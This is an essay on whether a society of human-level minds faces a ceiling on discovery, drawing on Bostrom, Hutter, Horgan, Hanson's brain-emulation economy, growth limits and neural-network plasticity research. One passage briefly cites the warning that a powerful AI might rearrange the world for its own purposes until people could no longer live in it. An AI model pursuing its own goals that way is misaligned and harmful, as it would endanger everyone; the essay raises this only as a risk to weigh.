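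Bostrom's remark that humans are probably the least intelligent species able to start a technological civilisation doesn't imply that human-level minds have a ceiling. If universality is true, a species only just intelligent enough to start a civilisation may still be able to discover everything, though slowly. The remark also leaves open how much better a mind could be and whether humans could make one.

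The second premise is less secure, because designing a better mind might be beyond human-level minds. A society could then learn almost everything else and still be stuck. But people may not need to understand a better mind to produce one. Human brains evolved without anyone understanding them, and farmers bred better crops long before anyone knew about genes. Bostrom's essay lists several routes to better minds, including genetic selection, drugs and artificial intelligence. He thought imitating the brain was more certain to succeed than inventing a mind from scratch, because researchers can copy, piece by piece, a system they already know can think. A copy would only be a human-level mind, but Salamon and Bostrom add that people can edit and test software quickly, so they could try a great many variations.

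Trial and error works only if people can tell which variation is better. They can judge a mind that proves theorems or predicts experiments by checking its results. They would find this harder with questions of strategy or philosophy, where a brilliant answer and a persuasive mistake may look alike. A society might therefore produce minds that are superhuman at checkable tasks long before it could recognise a mind that was better in every respect. Those minds would be enough to get past the ceiling for many scientific and technical discoveries.

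A society might also stop before it learned how to improve its minds. The argument assumes that it gets close to a hard ceiling, but a practical ceiling could stop it much earlier. In Jones's Empty Planet, for example, the society runs out of researchers while many discoveries are still within their abilities, possibly including how to design a better mind.

The third premise fails if the society decides against better minds and enforces the decision. It would have serious reasons to do so. Bostrom warns that superintelligence could threaten humanity's existence, and Salamon and Bostrom explain that a powerful AI might rearrange the world for its own purposes until people could no longer live in it. But a society with incurable diseases and almost no progress left to make would also have strong reasons to take the risk.

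A ban on better minds would have to last as long as the society did, and a single group could break it. If the chance of a breach were 1% in each generation, the ban would have a 37% chance of surviving 100 generations and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500. If each generation instead halved the risk it inherited by improving enforcement, the ban would have about a 98% chance of lasting forever. A society could therefore keep its minds at the human level indefinitely, but only if enforcement keeps improving or something else makes a breach impossible.

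Outsiders who control the computers running a virtual society could also stop its inhabitants from altering their own minds, whatever the inhabitants wanted. The ban would last only as long as the outsiders kept control and enforced it.

If a society did improve its minds, it might only replace one ceiling with another. Bostrom's essay describes an intelligence explosion, in which a machine designs a smarter version of itself, that version designs a smarter one, and each round takes less time than the last. However fast the rounds became, the total gain would approach a limit if each redesign added only half as much ability as the one before.

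## Limits that would bind any mind

A superintelligence playing tic-tac-toe against a careful child would only draw, because a child can learn to play the game perfectly. Better minds can raise a ceiling set by weak memory, slow learning or poor judgement, but not one set by the subject itself or the laws of physics. A society that reaches the second kind of ceiling loses nothing by keeping its minds at the human level.

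### Whether intelligence has a maximum

Hutter suggests that the universe may contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect player of the board game Go. Chess has about 5 × 10^44 possible positions. Go has about 2 × 10^170, far more than the observable universe has atoms, so no machine could store the best move for each one. Probably no mind can play Go perfectly, but some can come much closer than others, and computer programs have played it better than any human since 2017.

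To ask whether intelligence in general has a maximum, Hutter uses a formula that he and the computer scientist Shane Legg published in 2007. It gives every agent a score, Υ (upsilon), between 0 and 1:

Υ = the sum, over all computable environments, of 2^(−*K*) × *V*

Here *V* is the agent's expected success in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Simpler environments count for more. A 10-bit environment has a weight of about 1 in 1,000, and a 20-bit environment about 1 in a million. The weights add up to no more than 1, so no agent can score above 1.

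AIXI, a mathematical ideal, has the highest score of any agent. It considers every computable explanation of its observations and chooses the action with the best expected result. No computer can run AIXI exactly, so real minds can only approach its score.

Small differences between scores near the maximum may still be important. Hutter points out that converting each score Υ to 1 ÷ (1 − Υ) keeps agents in the same order but removes the upper limit. Scores of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 become 10, 100 and 1,000. He finds the original scale more natural, but adds that in a society of nearly perfect agents, a tiny advantage might decide who wins, as split seconds do in a race.

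A mind with the maximum possible intelligence can still have much to learn. AIXI starts with no knowledge of the particular world it is in and learns from each observation. A society of the best possible minds could still have most of its discoveries ahead of it.

Hutter doubts that humans are near maximum intelligence but can't rule it out. He sees no good reason why they should be, since humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs than worms, in ways that go beyond speed. But people often judge behaviour irrational and later find that it makes sense for a different goal, so humans may be better at achieving their goals than they seem. In his Overcoming Bias post *Hutter on Singularity*, Robin Hanson reads him as unsure whether a mind could be much more intelligent than a human rather than just faster. If humans are near the maximum, better minds would differ from them mainly in speed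 and information, and a society would lose little if its members' cognition stayed fixed.

### Predictions that discovery will end

Stent's 1969 prediction relied partly on a claim about motivation. According to Dickerson and Delbrück, he thought progress limits itself because insecurity gives people the drive to control their surroundings, but success makes them secure, and secure parents don't pass the drive on to their children. Stent saw the hippies as early signs of a comfortable Golden Age in which hardly anyone would want to discover anything.

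Vinge reports that Stent expected minds more intelligent than humans to invalidate his projections. If comfort ends progress, those minds would have to stay curious despite it.

Dickerson replied with a comparison to the first farmers. If they had measured progress by the number of species they domesticated, it would have seemed to stop soon after grasses, sheep and cattle. But the food surplus freed people to develop metalworking and writing. A hunter would have seen little use for writing, and would have welcomed metalworking without seeing how a society of hunters could ever develop it. So one subject can run out while people open up others.

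John Horgan claims that pure science, the attempt to understand nature for its own sake, is ending. In an essay for Edge, he calls past success the greatest barrier to further progress. Scientists have discovered the basic particles and forces, the expansion of the universe, evolution and the structure of DNA. Horgan believes this picture is essentially true, so later researchers can add details but nothing as profound. If he is right, even better minds would make no more revolutionary discoveries in pure science.

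Part of his case rests on what experiments can reach, rather than on how complete the scientific picture is. String theory, a proposed unified theory of physics, describes objects as small relative to a proton as a proton is to the solar system. Testing them directly would take a particle accelerator 1,000 light years around. Any mind would face that obstacle, though a better mind might think of an indirect test.

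In 2002 Horgan bet the physicist Michio Kaku $1,000 that nobody would win a Nobel Prize for a unified theory by 2020, and won the bet. He told Flux (2026) that he did not retract the book's thesis, though he still saw some hope of revolutionary advances. Horgan (2025) suggests in *The End of Physics?* that quantum computers might revive the exchange between theory and experiment.

In 1998, a year after Horgan's Edge essay, astronomers made a discovery that fits his thesis badly: the expansion of the universe is speeding up. The cause, which physicists call dark energy, makes up about two-thirds of the energy in the universe. Horgan considers a fact more fundamental the more widely it applies in space and time, and by that test dark energy is very fundamental. He could answer that physicists can describe it with a constant Einstein added to his equations in 1917.

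The usual reply to Horgan is that people 100 years ago also thought science was finished. Horgan objects that the story of a US patent official who resigned because there was nothing left to invent is false, and that physicists in the 1890s were still arguing about whether atoms existed. But Albert Michelson, an eminent physicist, said in 1894 that most of the great underlying principles of physics seemed to be firmly established. Radioactivity, quantum theory and relativity all followed within 11 years.

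In 1981 Stephen Hawking suggested that physicists might have a theory of everything by 1999, but they still don't have one. His mistake isn't evidence against Horgan, who expected the search to get stuck.

Failed announcements that discovery was nearly over show that scientists are poor judges of how much remains to be discovered, but not that there will always be more. Such announcements would be wrong whether discovery had no ceiling or had one that people were still far from reaching. Past success is also weak evidence against a ceiling, because the record is so short. The grantmaker Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, points out that Isaac Asimov's history of science and discovery begins in 4 million BC but spends 553 of its 654 pages on the years after 1500.

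### Arriving slowly or stopping short

Technology might have an end point even if science doesn't. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposes the *technological completion conjecture*, which states that if people don't effectively stop developing science and technology, they will eventually obtain every important basic capability that possible technology could provide. In later work he calls the end point *technological maturity*, a state in which a civilisation's economic productivity and control over nature are close to the feasible maximum. That is a ceiling for every mind. If the conjecture is true, it makes no difference in the long run which technologies people work on first, because a neglected technology gets easier to develop as instruments and general understanding improve, until even a small effort is enough.

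Bostrom gives two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult for any amount of effort to produce, or people might never develop it even though other research continued.

Difficulty alone doesn't imply that people would never develop a technology. Bostrom argues that if it requires a long series of steps and each is feasible, people will develop it given enough time. For people never to succeed, the system would have to be so complex and so intolerant of errors that they could neither build it by trial and error nor test its parts separately.

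Suppose a machine has 10,000 parts and engineers get each part right 99.9% of the time. If they can test the parts one by one, they need to make about 10,010 of them. If they can only test the finished machine, and one bad part ruins it, they have to build about 22,000 machines on average before one works. With 100,000 parts, they would need more than 10^43. Better minds that made a tenth as many errors would need about three attempts at the smaller machine, so human-level minds could get stuck on machines that can only be tested whole well before better minds would.

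Adding safeguards doesn't always help. Bostrom mentions that every extra guard at a secure site is one more person an attacker might recruit. If an attacker could recruit 1 guard in 100, a site with 100 guards would have a 63% chance of employing at least one who could be recruited.

But such barriers would stop progress well below maturity only if they blocked every route to further advance, which Bostrom considers unlikely. His argument is less reassuring for a society with fixed cognition, because his routes include artificial intelligence and biotechnology, which this society can't use to make better minds to overcome the remaining barriers.

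The society also has to survive long enough to reach maturity. On the less hopeful of the earlier estimates, 10 million researchers would need about 10,000 years for a tenfold gain in knowledge and about 10 million years for the next. If the risk of extinction were 1 in 10,000 each year, the society would have a 37% chance of surviving to make the first gain and practically no chance of making the second. Bostrom suggests that the risk could fall once people lived in several solar systems. Unless it falls a long way, a society that could slowly reach maturity would go extinct first.

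### Growth and the number of atoms

No kind of mind could sustain rapid economic growth forever. In *Limits To Growth*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson calculated what would happen if the world economy kept doubling every 15 years. Karnofsky repeated the calculation with 2% annual growth. Both compared their results with the number of atoms in our galaxy, which is at most about 10^70.

| Steady growth | Duration | Size compared with today's economy | Economies of today's size per atom |
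|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 8,200 years | 3 × 10^70 | 3 |
| 2% a year | 10,000 years | 10^86 | 10^16 |
| Doubling every 15 years | 10,000 years | 10^200 | 10^130 |

Even assuming access to the whole galaxy is generous, because nobody could cross it in 10,000 years without travelling faster than light. Energy would run short much sooner. Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date* estimates that energy use would match the output of every star in the galaxy within roughly 2,500 years if it kept growing by about 2% a year. At that growth rate, waste heat would boil water at the Earth's surface in a little over 400 years.

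Faster growth only means reaching the limit sooner. Karnofsky calculates that an economy would reach it within about 250 years if it doubled every year, and within about 20 years if it doubled every month.

The economist Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib (2009) that economics is about value, not matter. If people accept virtual goods in place of real ones, everyone could rule a simulated universe, and a shortage of atoms need not stop growth.

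Hanson replied that no experience could be valuable enough. His version of the growth would allow living standards of 10^140 times subsistence, if each atom supported one person. Suppose a person at subsistence level is cautious about risk and regards a hundredfold rise in income as only ten times better. If that valuation held all the way up to 10^140 times subsistence, this person would turn down a guaranteed twentyfold rise for a chance to roll 69 ten-sided dice and win the highest living standard only if every die came up 1. Hanson doubts that any simulation could be enjoyable enough for people to choose the dice.

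In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky gives Caplan's side even more generous assumptions. Suppose the best second of someone's life is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, and every atom in the galaxy is a person who enjoys a year of such seconds. Growth of 2% would reach that level in about 9,000 years. (Karnofsky's figure is 9,150, because he counts ten times too many seconds in a year.) By year 10,000, each person's year would have to be about 300 million times better still. He concedes this doesn't prove such growth impossible.

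The blog Unenumerated (2009) suggested that there might be more "room at the bottom" than Hanson's count of atoms allows. But steady percentage growth would use up the extra room quickly. Even if people got a billion billion times as much value out of each atom, 2% annual growth could continue for only about 2,100 more years.

These calculations rule out rapid exponential growth, but not all progress. In the earlier example of a slowdown, knowledge took 33 million years to grow a hundredfold, and the number of atoms available doesn't rule that out. Knowledge can also grow faster than economic value, since people may go on learning things that hardly raise anyone's living standard. Business Insider's *Futurist economist predicts permanent slowdown within one million years* quotes a passage from Hanson's later book *The Age of Em* that limits the claim to value for "human-like psychologies",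 so creatures with very different desires might gain more.

A more general argument does imply a hard ceiling. Bostrom points out that a closed system with a finite number of possible states must eventually either stop changing or repeat itself. The accelerating expansion of the universe puts most galaxies permanently out of reach, so a society can probably use only a finite amount of matter, and its brains, books and computers can store only a finite amount of information. But this ceiling is very high. If each atom in the galaxy stored one bit, the galaxy would hold 10^70 bits, compared with perhaps 10^15 for the text of every book ever published. Practical ceilings would almost certainly stop a society long before it used all that storage.

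### Countless designs and useful ones

Some economists expect new ideas to keep coming because there are so many ways to combine things. Paul Romer illustrated this with chemical mixtures. Suppose people mix any four of about 100 elements in whole-number proportions from 1 to 10, with at least one element at 1. That gives more than 13 billion recipes, and testing 1,000 a day would take about 37,000 years.

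In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), Martin Weitzman modelled an economy in which people make new ideas by pairing old ones. A hundred ideas form 4,950 pairs, and a thousand form 499,500. The number of possible ideas soon exceeds what people can develop, so growth depends on how much effort they can put into making the combinations usable.

But most combinations are worthless. A pack of 52 cards has about 8 × 10^67 possible orders, so almost every thorough shuffle produces a new one, but nobody learns anything from it. Hutter notes that a library of all possible books would contain no information. To find a particular book, a reader would need a catalogue number about as long as the book.

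Horgan considers a similar comparison with chess, whose few rules allow a practically endless number of games. He grants that it has some validity for applied science, which he thinks has much further to go. It is less useful for pure science, because a new game of chess follows the old rules. Horgan also argued in 1997 that the limits of applied science were coming into sight, citing fusion power, ageing and cancer. He wrote that US cancer death rates had stayed roughly flat for 50 years, but by 2022 they were about a third below their 1991 peak.

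How much a society can gain from combinations depends on how common the very good ones are. Charles Jones's *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2023) treats the value of each recipe as a random draw and assumes that people use the best recipe they have found. The table shows the average value of the best recipe under three assumptions. In the first, values are spread evenly between 0 and 10. In the second, each extra unit of value makes a recipe about 2.7 times rarer. In the third, a recipe that is twice as good is only four times as rare.

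| Recipes tried | Maximum value of 10 | Each extra unit 2.7 times rarer | Twice as good, four times as rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1 | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| 1,000 | 9.99 | 7.5 | 56 |
| 1 million | just under 10 | 14.4 | 1,772 |
| 1 trillion | just under 10 | 28.2 | 1.8 million |

Only one of the three societies has a hard ceiling, even though all three can have the same number of untried recipes. Under the middle assumption, if a society tests a constant number of recipes a year, its progress grows only with the logarithm of time. Jones shows that exponential growth is still possible if the number of ingredients grows exponentially and people can evaluate every combination. Each new ingredient then doubles the number of recipes and adds about 0.7 to the value of the best one.

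New designs can't raise a maximum set by physics. Vinding points out in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* that electric motors are already about 90% efficient. Even a perfect motor would do only about 11% more work with the same electricity. The best solar panels exceed 40%, so their efficiency can't triple. People can sometimes avoid such a limit by changing the task, as when a video call replaces a car journey. But nobody knows whether the supply of valuable new tasks is endless.

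Better minds could choose more wisely which recipes to test. Suppose they could discard 999 of every 1,000 recipes without testing them and always keep the best one. They would then get as far with one test as human-level minds get with 1,000. If value has a maximum, both would approach the same ceiling, but the better minds would approach it sooner. If each extra unit of value makes a recipe 2.7 times rarer, the better minds would stay about seven units ahead. If a recipe that is twice as good is only four times as rare, their best recipe would be about 32 times as valuable as the best one found by human-level minds. In all three cases, human-level minds could keep up by testing recipes 1,000 times faster.

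## A society of human-level minds sped up inside a computer

People could test at least some recipes 1,000 times faster if they were software themselves. Hutter imagines uploading human minds into a simulated world like Second Life, where players build houses, trade and socialise. He assumes that a powerful enough computer can reproduce every process in nature, including thought. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), a blog post that reproduces a passage from Bostrom's 2014 book, describes an emulation that runs 10,000 times faster than a brain and could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

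Nobody can build such a society yet. In September 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presented a map of a fly's brain and central nervous system. The map covers more than 166,000 neurons (Tom's Hardware, *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*), while a human brain has about 86 billion. Programmers soon connected models based on the map to video games, but Mineault writes that "we have not uploaded flies" (*Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, 2026). Most of the demonstrations he could check did not run the full loop from sensing to moving. One simulated fly that played a rhythm game had trained so heavily on one track that it failed on others.

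### Four uses of computing power

What a virtual society gains depends on how it uses its computing power.

| Case | What insiders notice | What outsiders see | Effect on progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power stays fixed | Ordinary social and technical change | A society developing at a familiar pace | Same rate, same reach |
| Extra power speeds up everyone and their surroundings | Nothing, unless they can see outside, where everything slows down | A society racing ahead | Faster per outside year, but not per subjective year; same reach |
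| Extra power adds inhabitants | A growing population with more inventions | More activity at the same pace | Faster by either clock; the society may be able to sustain more knowledge |
| Minds run faster than their surroundings | Slow surroundings and more time to think | Quicker, better-considered decisions | Thinking speeds up, but observation doesn't; same reach |

If computing power were fixed, people would keep producing inventions, fashions and art, all as software. They could copy objects with almost no effort and develop new designs by artificial evolution. But they couldn't build a faster computer, because anything they built would share the processing power of the machine they lived in. Hutter thinks such a society might change abruptly or even collapse, but considers an intelligence explosion implausible, even with better algorithms.

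If the whole simulated world sped up uniformly, its clocks and sunsets would speed up along with its inhabitants' thoughts. Outsiders could record events inside and replay them in slow motion, but they would fall further and further behind until their equipment could no longer keep up. Even a complete record might look like noise, because the inhabitants would have good reasons to compress their data, and perfectly compressed data is indistinguishable from random data.

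Hutter quotes an argument by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that takes this to an extreme. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of the researchers' subjective time, and the researchers run on the computers. The first doubling takes two years in the outside world, the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into four years, and the researchers would experience an infinite amount of time. Hutter expects the laws of physics to prevent this. Even if they didn't, a society with a hard ceiling would never pass it, though a society whose progress only slowed down could reach any level.

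A more modest speed-up can make slowing progress look like steady growth to outsiders. Suppose knowledge grows as the cube root of subjective time and engineers double the society's speed every outside year. Total subjective time then roughly doubles each year, so the growth of knowledge that outsiders see settles at about 26% a year. The inhabitants see their progress slow, because each doubling of knowledge takes eight times as much subjective time as the last.

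Adding inhabitants does not make anyone think faster or better. Hutter compares a large society to an ant colony, which seems more intelligent than any of its ants, but he sees no clear relationship between the number of people making a decision and its quality. A larger population can still raise the level at which culture plateaus, as in Henrich's model.

Minds that run faster than their surroundings have more time to think about each observation but make fewer observations per subjective year. A teacup takes about 0.4 seconds to fall from a table, which would feel like more than an hour to a mind running at 10,000 times human speed. Hutter suspects there is a limit to how much anyone can do with limited information. A virtual society that speeds up as a whole has the same problem when it observes the outside world. Its astronomers, for example, would experience a very long wait between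 telescope pictures.

Hutter expects competition for computing power to favour increasingly intelligent minds, so a virtual society would need some rule or obstacle to keep intelligence fixed.

### What people can learn inside a simulation

Hutter points out that isolated inhabitants who knew how their world was computed would not need to search for a theory of everything, because they would already have it. If they didn't know the code, they could try to work it out by experiment, but they would only discover the rules the programmers had chosen.

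People in a virtual society could know its rules completely and still spend centuries working out what follows from them. The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, published in 1970, has rules that fit in a few sentences. Each square on a grid is alive or dead, and its next state depends only on its current state and how many of its eight neighbours are alive. Some patterns repeat after a fixed number of steps. Enthusiasts took until 2023 to find patterns that repeat after 19 and 41 steps, which completed a proof that every number of steps is possible. Mathematics and software would give people in a virtual society similar room for discovery.

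The sped-up society couldn't discover new laws of the outside world by simulation alone. A simulated particle accelerator can produce only the particles its program allows. If programmers in 1990 had built a simulated universe without dark energy, no astronomer inside would have found that its expansion was speeding up. Simulations can reveal unexpected consequences of a theory, or show that it conflicts with existing data, but they can't supply new measurements.

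Engineering falls between the two. The physical laws that govern ordinary materials are well known, so people could design bridges, engines and chips inside a simulation. But known laws can be too difficult to apply exactly. A full description of a quantum system doubles in size with each added two-state particle, so describing 300 of them takes about 10^90 numbers, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Engineers would have to use approximations, and they would need evidence from outside the simulation to know when an approximation failed. Quantum computers could help with some of these calculations.

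Their computers might also seem very slow. The LessWrong essay *subjective relativity time dilation and divergence* notes that ordinary computers don't get faster when minds on the same kind of hardware do. For a mind running a million times faster than a human, a processor that carries out a billion steps a second would complete only 1,000 steps per subjective second. That is slower than ENIAC, a computer from 1945 that could do 5,000 additions a second. A society could compensate by using many processors at once, but only for calculations that can be split into parts. Speeding up the inhabitants "and their surroundings alike" therefore requires faster computers both to run their minds and for them to use.

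### How far apart people can live

Light takes about 0.07 seconds to travel halfway round the Earth. That delay would feel like just over a minute to a mind running 1,000 times faster than a human's, and like about 19 hours to one running a million times faster. Signals in optical fibre take about 50% longer.

In *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, Henson argues that these delays would break a fast society into small communities. He assumes that people can talk comfortably if a signal's round trip takes no more than two subjective seconds. People thinking at human speed could then be 300,000 km apart, most of the way to the Moon, but at a million times that speed they could be only 300 metres apart.

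Henson imagines communities living in hollow spheres in the deep ocean, where water can cool their hardware. Each mind occupies a cube 10 cm across, and the cubes form a single layer. A sphere 300 metres wide has a surface of about 283,000 square metres, enough for 28 million minds. If everyone ran ten times faster, the sphere would have to be a tenth as wide and hold a hundredth as many minds.

| Speed compared with a human | One-way delay to the other side of the Earth | Width of a community that can talk comfortably | Minds in one layer |
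|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 times | 11 minutes | 30 km | 280 billion |
| 100,000 times | 1.9 hours | 3 km | 2.8 billion |
| 1 million times | 19 hours | 300 m | 28 million |
| 10 million times | 7.7 days | 30 m | 280,000 |
| 100 million times | 11 weeks | 3 m | 2,800 |

The population estimates depend heavily on the assumption that the cubes sit in a single layer. If engineers could cool a solid ball, 300 metres wide and made of these cubes, it would hold about 14 billion minds.

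The LessWrong essay compares life at a million times human speed to the era before the telegraph. When messages travelled slowly, new ideas and habits arose locally faster than they could spread, so languages and cultures diverged. In *Henson On Ems*, a reply on his blog, Robin Hanson objects that people have shared a culture even when messages took weeks. The size of cities has depended more on how far people can commute in an hour than on how far they can talk without delay. Fast minds might work mainly with close neighbours, but he expects them to have important contacts farther away too.

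History supports Hanson on this point. European scientists of the 18th century built on one another's work through letters and journals that took days or weeks to arrive, and a 19-hour delay is no worse than overnight post. The accumulation of knowledge depends on how many people eventually learn from one another, and some separation can help by letting groups try different approaches. At a billion times human speed, though, a message to the other side of the Earth would take about two subjective years.

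Bandwidth may matter more than delay. At a million times human speed, a connection that carries a gigabyte per second provides only a kilobyte per subjective second. A one-megabyte book would take about 17 subjective minutes to arrive. A 100-terabyte scientific dataset would take more than 3,000 subjective years, so distant communities could share their conclusions but not all their evidence.

### Hanson's economy of copies

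In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) describes an economy of brain emulations, or ems. He assumes that engineers can copy brains without understanding them well, and so can adjust them only in limited ways. His scenario nearly keeps cognition fixed, but it includes about a thousand useful adjustments, some of which might break that rule.

Running an em twice as fast costs about twice as much, from a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. Ems therefore choose speeds to suit their work. On the Jim Rutt Show podcast, Hanson estimated that a typical em would run at about 1,000 times human speed. At that speed, ems need to be within 15 km of one another to meet naturally in virtual reality. This standard is stricter than Henson's because it keeps delays below human reaction times.

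Managers run faster than the people they manage. According to *video robin hanson uploads economics 101*, a discussion of a talk by Robin Hanson, he described a boss who runs about 21 times faster than the staff and coordinates 64 teams alone. This boss uses a quarter of the company's total thinking time, but a single mind keeps track of everything. A critic in the discussion replies that the company may not need this arrangement if it can copy workers at will. Copies could do all the independent tasks, leaving only a sequence in which each task needs the result of the one before. Speed helps most with such a sequence, because extra workers can't shorten it.

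*Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Grace, 2015) explains that slowing an em down saves computing but not memory, so below some speed there is little more to save. Hanson used rough estimates of the brain's memory and computing needs to put this speed at around a ten-billionth of human speed. At that speed, the history of the universe would feel like about a year. Retired ems could live slowly and cheaply, and if a society lost some skill, it might speed up a retired expert to teach it again.

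Copying also lets a company train one em and then turn it into a million trained workers. If training takes 20 subjective years, this saves almost 20 million years of lessons. Hanson expects employers to want trainees whose results vary widely, because they need to keep only the best. For the work itself, he expects them to want ems who are all reliable. In his scenario, most wages go to copies of the thousand most productive people. A virtual society could therefore have millions of researchers as able as its best one, which today's societies can't achieve by finding talent. This improvement would end once everyone was as good as the best available human, and a society copied from so few people would risk sharing their blind spots.

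But copying trained people doesn't shorten their training. If reaching the frontier of knowledge takes longer than a mind can keep learning, no number of copies will get there.

Hanson expects this economy to double every few weeks or every month, compared with about every 15 years today. He says it would grow this fast mainly because factories can produce workers as quickly as machines, and that ems' speed contributes little. He also expects innovation to matter less to growth than it does now, because the economy can expand by adding more of the same kinds of workers and machines. The size of the economy would therefore be a poor measure of its knowledge.

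Even this growth would seem slow to those inside. At 1,000 times human speed, a month outside lasts about 83 subjective years, so a typical em would see the economy double about once in an ordinary human lifetime. Hutter likewise notes that when people in one society live at different speeds, its progress seems slower to those who live faster.

### Whether software minds grow old

Software minds may lose the ability to learn even without ageing bodies. Vinge expected a mind of fixed capacity to resemble a "repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years. If the mind ran at a million times human speed, those years would pass in a day or two of outside time. He guessed that a mind at this speed would burn out within a few weeks of outside time. Hanson expects ems to become too inflexible to compete with younger ones after only a few subjective centuries.

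In *Rot*, an episode of the podcast Minds Almost Meeting with the philosopher Agnes Callard, Hanson explains this by analogy with software. A computer file can stay identical for a century, but programs become harder to modify as people adapt them to new uses. Each change tends to make parts of the program depend on one another, so later changes have to alter several parts at once. Hanson thinks brains probably become harder to change in a similar way as they learn. If so, copying a brain perfectly into a computer would not prevent this.

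*Why Does Software Rot?*, a post on Hanson's blog, quotes the computer scientist Daniel Lemire's objection that the operating system Linux and the web server Apache, though old and heavily modified, have become more flexible with age. Hanson replies that such systems last because their basic structure suits a stable problem. People can keep adding to a good structure, but a new problem may need a different one, and then it is easier to start again. Similarly, a mind might keep learning about its own field for centuries without being able to accept a fundamentally new approach.

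In *Can you think of exceptions?*, from the comments on Hanson's blog, a reader objects that muscles and livers also decline with age, although their tasks never change. Mental decline could have the same biological causes, in which case an emulation that left out the damage would stay young.

Artificial neural networks have no cells to decay, but they can still lose the ability to learn, which is some evidence that learning alone can cause the problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes networks that learn well early in training but can't learn from better data later. In one experiment, 100 steps of excessive early training harmed a network's performance for hundreds of thousands of later steps. Researchers call this loss of plasticity, and *AltNet* (2025) reports that its precise cause is still unknown.

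*Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) finds that loss of plasticity is less serious when tasks change gradually than when they switch abruptly, as they did in earlier experiments. Brains differ from these networks in many ways, so the experiments don't show how long an emulated person would remain flexible. But because artificial networks also lose plasticity, Hanson's explanation is more plausible than it would be if only biological systems did.

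Engineers can often restore a network's ability to learn by resetting all or part of it. One method trains several networks together and resets one at a time, so the others preserve what the group has learned. A virtual society could do something similar by raising children or restarting people from copies saved in their youth. The restarted people would have to learn everything discovered since the copy was made, but older colleagues could teach them.

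If minds stayed flexible for even a few centuries, the ceiling set by the time it takes to learn would rise. In the earlier career example, learning for 300 years instead of 60 would raise the ceiling from 600 units to 3,000. This gain comes from living longer in subjective time, so it would be the same at any speed.

### Experiments on copied people

Karnofsky argues in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* that copying people could increase knowledge as well as production. Someone with a difficult problem could make hundreds of copies, have each try a different approach, and keep the one that succeeded. Copies could also spend years studying a philosophical question and then report back to the original.

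Karnofsky expects the greatest change in social science, which he thinks has advanced more slowly than natural science because clean experiments on people are hard to run. For example, it is hard to test whether meditation makes people happier, because people who choose to meditate differ in many ways from people who don't. Randomized trials need large groups to average out these differences. In a virtual society, one copy of a person could meditate for several years while another did not. The two would start with the same memories, personality and abilities.

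Trials on copies of the same person could need far fewer subjects. An ordinary trial needs about 390 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a small effect, a fifth of a standard deviation. If two copies of the same person tended to have similar results, with a correlation of 0.9, about 40 pairs would be enough. The advantage would shrink if small accidents made the copies' lives very different.

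People could test institutions too, by running copies of a whole town under different laws or school systems. At 1,000 times human speed, 30 years of subjective time would take about 11 days outside. But 20 versions of a town of 10,000 people would use 6 million years of subjective life, which the society could have spent on other research. If the experiments revealed better ways to teach or share discoveries, they could raise the society's cultural plateau without improving anyone's mind. The experiments would be less useful for predicting how people outside would behave, since money, illness and physical danger might work differently inside the computer.

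Karnofsky warns that the same technology would permit terrible abuse unless the copies had enforceable rights and gave informed consent. Rules protecting them would limit which experiments people could run. He adds that whoever controlled a virtual world could program it to reset to an earlier state whenever something unwelcome happened, such as a change of government. A ruler who used this power to suppress new ideas could stop progress far below any limit set by the inhabitants' minds.

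### A shorter wait, but no greater reach

Acceleration lets a society reach sooner what it could eventually have reached at normal speed, but doesn't by itself extend what the society can reach. The earlier estimates for 10 million researchers, with β at 3, show how much time this saves if every part of research speeds up.

| Gain in knowledge | Human speed | 1,000 times faster | 1 million times faster |
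|---|---|---|---|
| First tenfold gain | 10,000 years | 10 years | 3.7 days |
| Second tenfold gain | 10 million years | 10,000 years | 10 years |
| Third tenfold gain | 10 billion years | 10 million years | 10,000 years |

Each thousandfold increase in speed therefore allows only one more tenfold gain in the same outside time. In the earlier example, where the stock of knowledge is limited to five units, a thousandfold speed-up would bring the society to four units in about 200 days instead of 555 years, but the society would still never reach ten.

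Speed can raise a practical ceiling on progress when the obstacle is a deadline set by the outside world. A society that needed a million years to learn how to deflect an asteroid could do so in a century of outside time if it ran at 10,000 times human speed. Speed wouldn't protect it in the same way from its own wars and political crises, because those would speed up too.

Speed also doesn't help when the obstacle is limited energy. If a faster mind uses proportionally more power, a subjective year uses the same energy whether it takes a year or half a minute in the outside world.

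On a computer of fixed size, people can run faster only if there are fewer of them. A computer that can run a billion minds at human speed could instead run a million at 1,000 times human speed, or a thousand at a million times. Each choice gives the same total amount of thinking per outside year. The smaller societies waste less of it on duplicated research, but they have fewer people to preserve and improve difficult skills. In the earlier version of Henrich's model where harder skills are harder to copy, the plateau would fall from about 213 units for a billion learners to 144 for a million and 75 for a thousand. A smaller, faster society could therefore reach a lower ceiling sooner.

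## Steps that faster thinking cannot shorten

By the earlier estimate, a society running 1,000 times faster could increase its knowledge tenfold in 10 years instead of 10,000. This assumes that every part of its research speeds up. But a society studying the outside world would still have to wait months for crops to grow, years for builders to finish a telescope, and as long as before for patients to recover.

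This is the bottleneck argument:

1. Discovery is a mixture of thinking and waiting for experiments, construction and growth.
2. Faster minds shorten the thinking but not the waiting.
3. However fast the minds are, discovery therefore takes at least as long as the waiting.

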